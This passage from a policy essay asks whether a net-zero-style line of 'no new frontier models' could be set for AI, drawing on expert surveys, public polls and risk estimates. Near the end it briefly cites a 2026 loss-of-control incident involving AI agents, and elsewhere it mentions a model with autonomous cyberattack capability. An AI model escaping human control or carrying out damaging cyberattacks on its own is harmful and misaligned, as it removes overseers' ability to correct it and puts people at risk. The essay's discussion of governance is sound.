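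Respondents opposed letting companies decide alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, letting governments decide alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Almost everyone thought conflicts of interest could distort the process (1.54).

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. Only 116 people finished the survey, and every question was optional. About three in five of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they were.

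The survey's age is a bigger problem. It opened in the month the first reasoning models appeared, before DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or the halts of 2026. Experts who had seen GPT-5 beat a model with more training compute might rate compute lower still. They might also have to reconsider where the red lines are. Schuett and colleagues reproduce a list of red lines that Western and Chinese scientists drew up in March 2024. One is the ability to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026, may have crossed it. If so, a halt that exempted existing models would exempt one that these scientists thought nobody should build.

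### What polls show about the public

In the autumn of 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

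Neither figure separates views on new models from views on existing ones. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may want companies to stop training, to release models less often, or to stop putting chatbots into schools and offices. A halt to training would not address the last of these, which concerns the use of existing AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This result might understate support for halting only frontier training, because "stopping development" could also suggest an end to work on medical or scientific AI, and the same poll found people optimistic about scientific advances. But people might also see no difference between halting frontier training and stopping all AI development.

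*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is the closest result to the "no new oil and gas fields" line. Since no such system exists, a person can oppose building one and still use today's models. The result doesn't show whether those voters would oppose the next frontier model, which might be only somewhat better than the last.

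Public acceptance of existing AI is not secure either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But more respondents expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives, and they worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. Criminals can misuse existing models, so "no new frontier models" would not address much of the public's main fear.

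A poll could test the distinction by asking the same people two questions: "Should companies be allowed to train AI models more capable than today's best?" and "Should people be allowed to keep using the AI models that exist today?" Those who answered no to the first and yes to the second would be the natural supporters of an oil-style line. A third question could test how firm their support was by asking whether they would accept slower medical progress in return.

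### What an AI counterpart to the NZE would contain

The IEA could subtract the output of existing fields from demand because it had a climate goal and a common unit. An AI version would need a limit on risk, a forecast of the capability society needs, and a measure of what existing models can supply:

new capability needed = capability society needs − capability of existing models

If the answer were zero, society would need no new frontier models. If it were positive, the limit on risk would determine how much of the gap developers could try to fill.

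The climate limit is a temperature, which scientists can convert into a carbon budget. Governments could agree on a similar number for AI, such as a chance of catastrophe no higher than 1 in 1,000 for each new generation of models, but nobody can yet convert that into FLOP or test scores. If one expert estimated the next generation's risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the limit would forbid that generation on the first estimate and allow it on the second. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement that methods for estimating such risks are unreliable (1.23), and an average of exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release.

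Society's needs are difficult to forecast for a different reason, which is that some wants have no obvious ceiling. A cure for every cancer might require far more capability than any existing model has, and whether society "needs" that is a political question. But a forecast could start from the services people want. In the NZE, people still travel and heat their homes, but they use electricity instead of oil. The equivalent for AI would be to list services such as earlier diagnosis or better crop advice and ask which of them require a frontier model. The UN panel's November brief offers a start. As summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, building frontier models is not the only way for a country to benefit from AI, and task-specific applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

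The supply side of the calculation is the easiest to improve, though AI capability has no single unit like the barrel of oil. Bengio and colleagues call capability "jagged", because a model may answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Epoch AI's capability index puts models on one scale, but an average score does not show which services a model can deliver, or to whom. The UN brief also reports large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages, so a measure based on English would overstate the supply for much of the world. Closing those gaps might take more training data in those languages rather than a frontier run. The calculation should therefore treat each task and language separately, and it might show no need for new frontier models in some areas and a clear need in others.

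Someone would also have to connect these parts. Evans calls the NZE a "normative" scenario, as opposed to an exploratory one, which projects present policies and trends forward. Bengio and colleagues take the exploratory approach. They think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. To build a normative scenario, someone would first set an acceptable level of risk, then work out which of those futures, if any, stayed within it.

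### Whether experts disagree too much

Some people doubt that any institution could declare such a line, because experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. An official panel would look arbitrary if it chose one number from this range, and would give governments no more guidance than they have now if it published the whole range.

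Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason for a low limit. Governments need only agree that a risk is larger than they should accept, not how large it is. In the earlier invented example, a five-year halt would save lives on balance, despite delaying medical progress, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% would have to think that the halt would remove more than a fiftieth of it (0.4 ÷ 20), while someone who puts it at 2% would have to think that the halt would remove more than a fifth. Both could support the same treaty. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could not, because even eliminating the risk would reduce it by less than 0.4 points.

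Governments wrote the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement in 2015, although scientists had not proved it was the correct one, and the IEA worked out the consequences six years later. A limit on AI risk would also be a political choice, which experts could inform but not make. Tens of thousands of people took a similar view in late 2025, when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support. Under that proposal, the ban could begin without scientific consensus.

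Precaution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said in July that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement supports caution, but almost no powerful technology comes with such a guarantee.

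Precaution does not show why the line should fall at today's models either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But it found that stopping the incident was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents even now. An expert panel that took this finding seriously could put the line below the most capable existing models. The case for leaving those models in use is mainly practical, since people already depend on them and nobody can recall the open-weight ones. The IEA's exemption for approved fields also had a practical basis, but the agency could calculate how much oil those fields would add.
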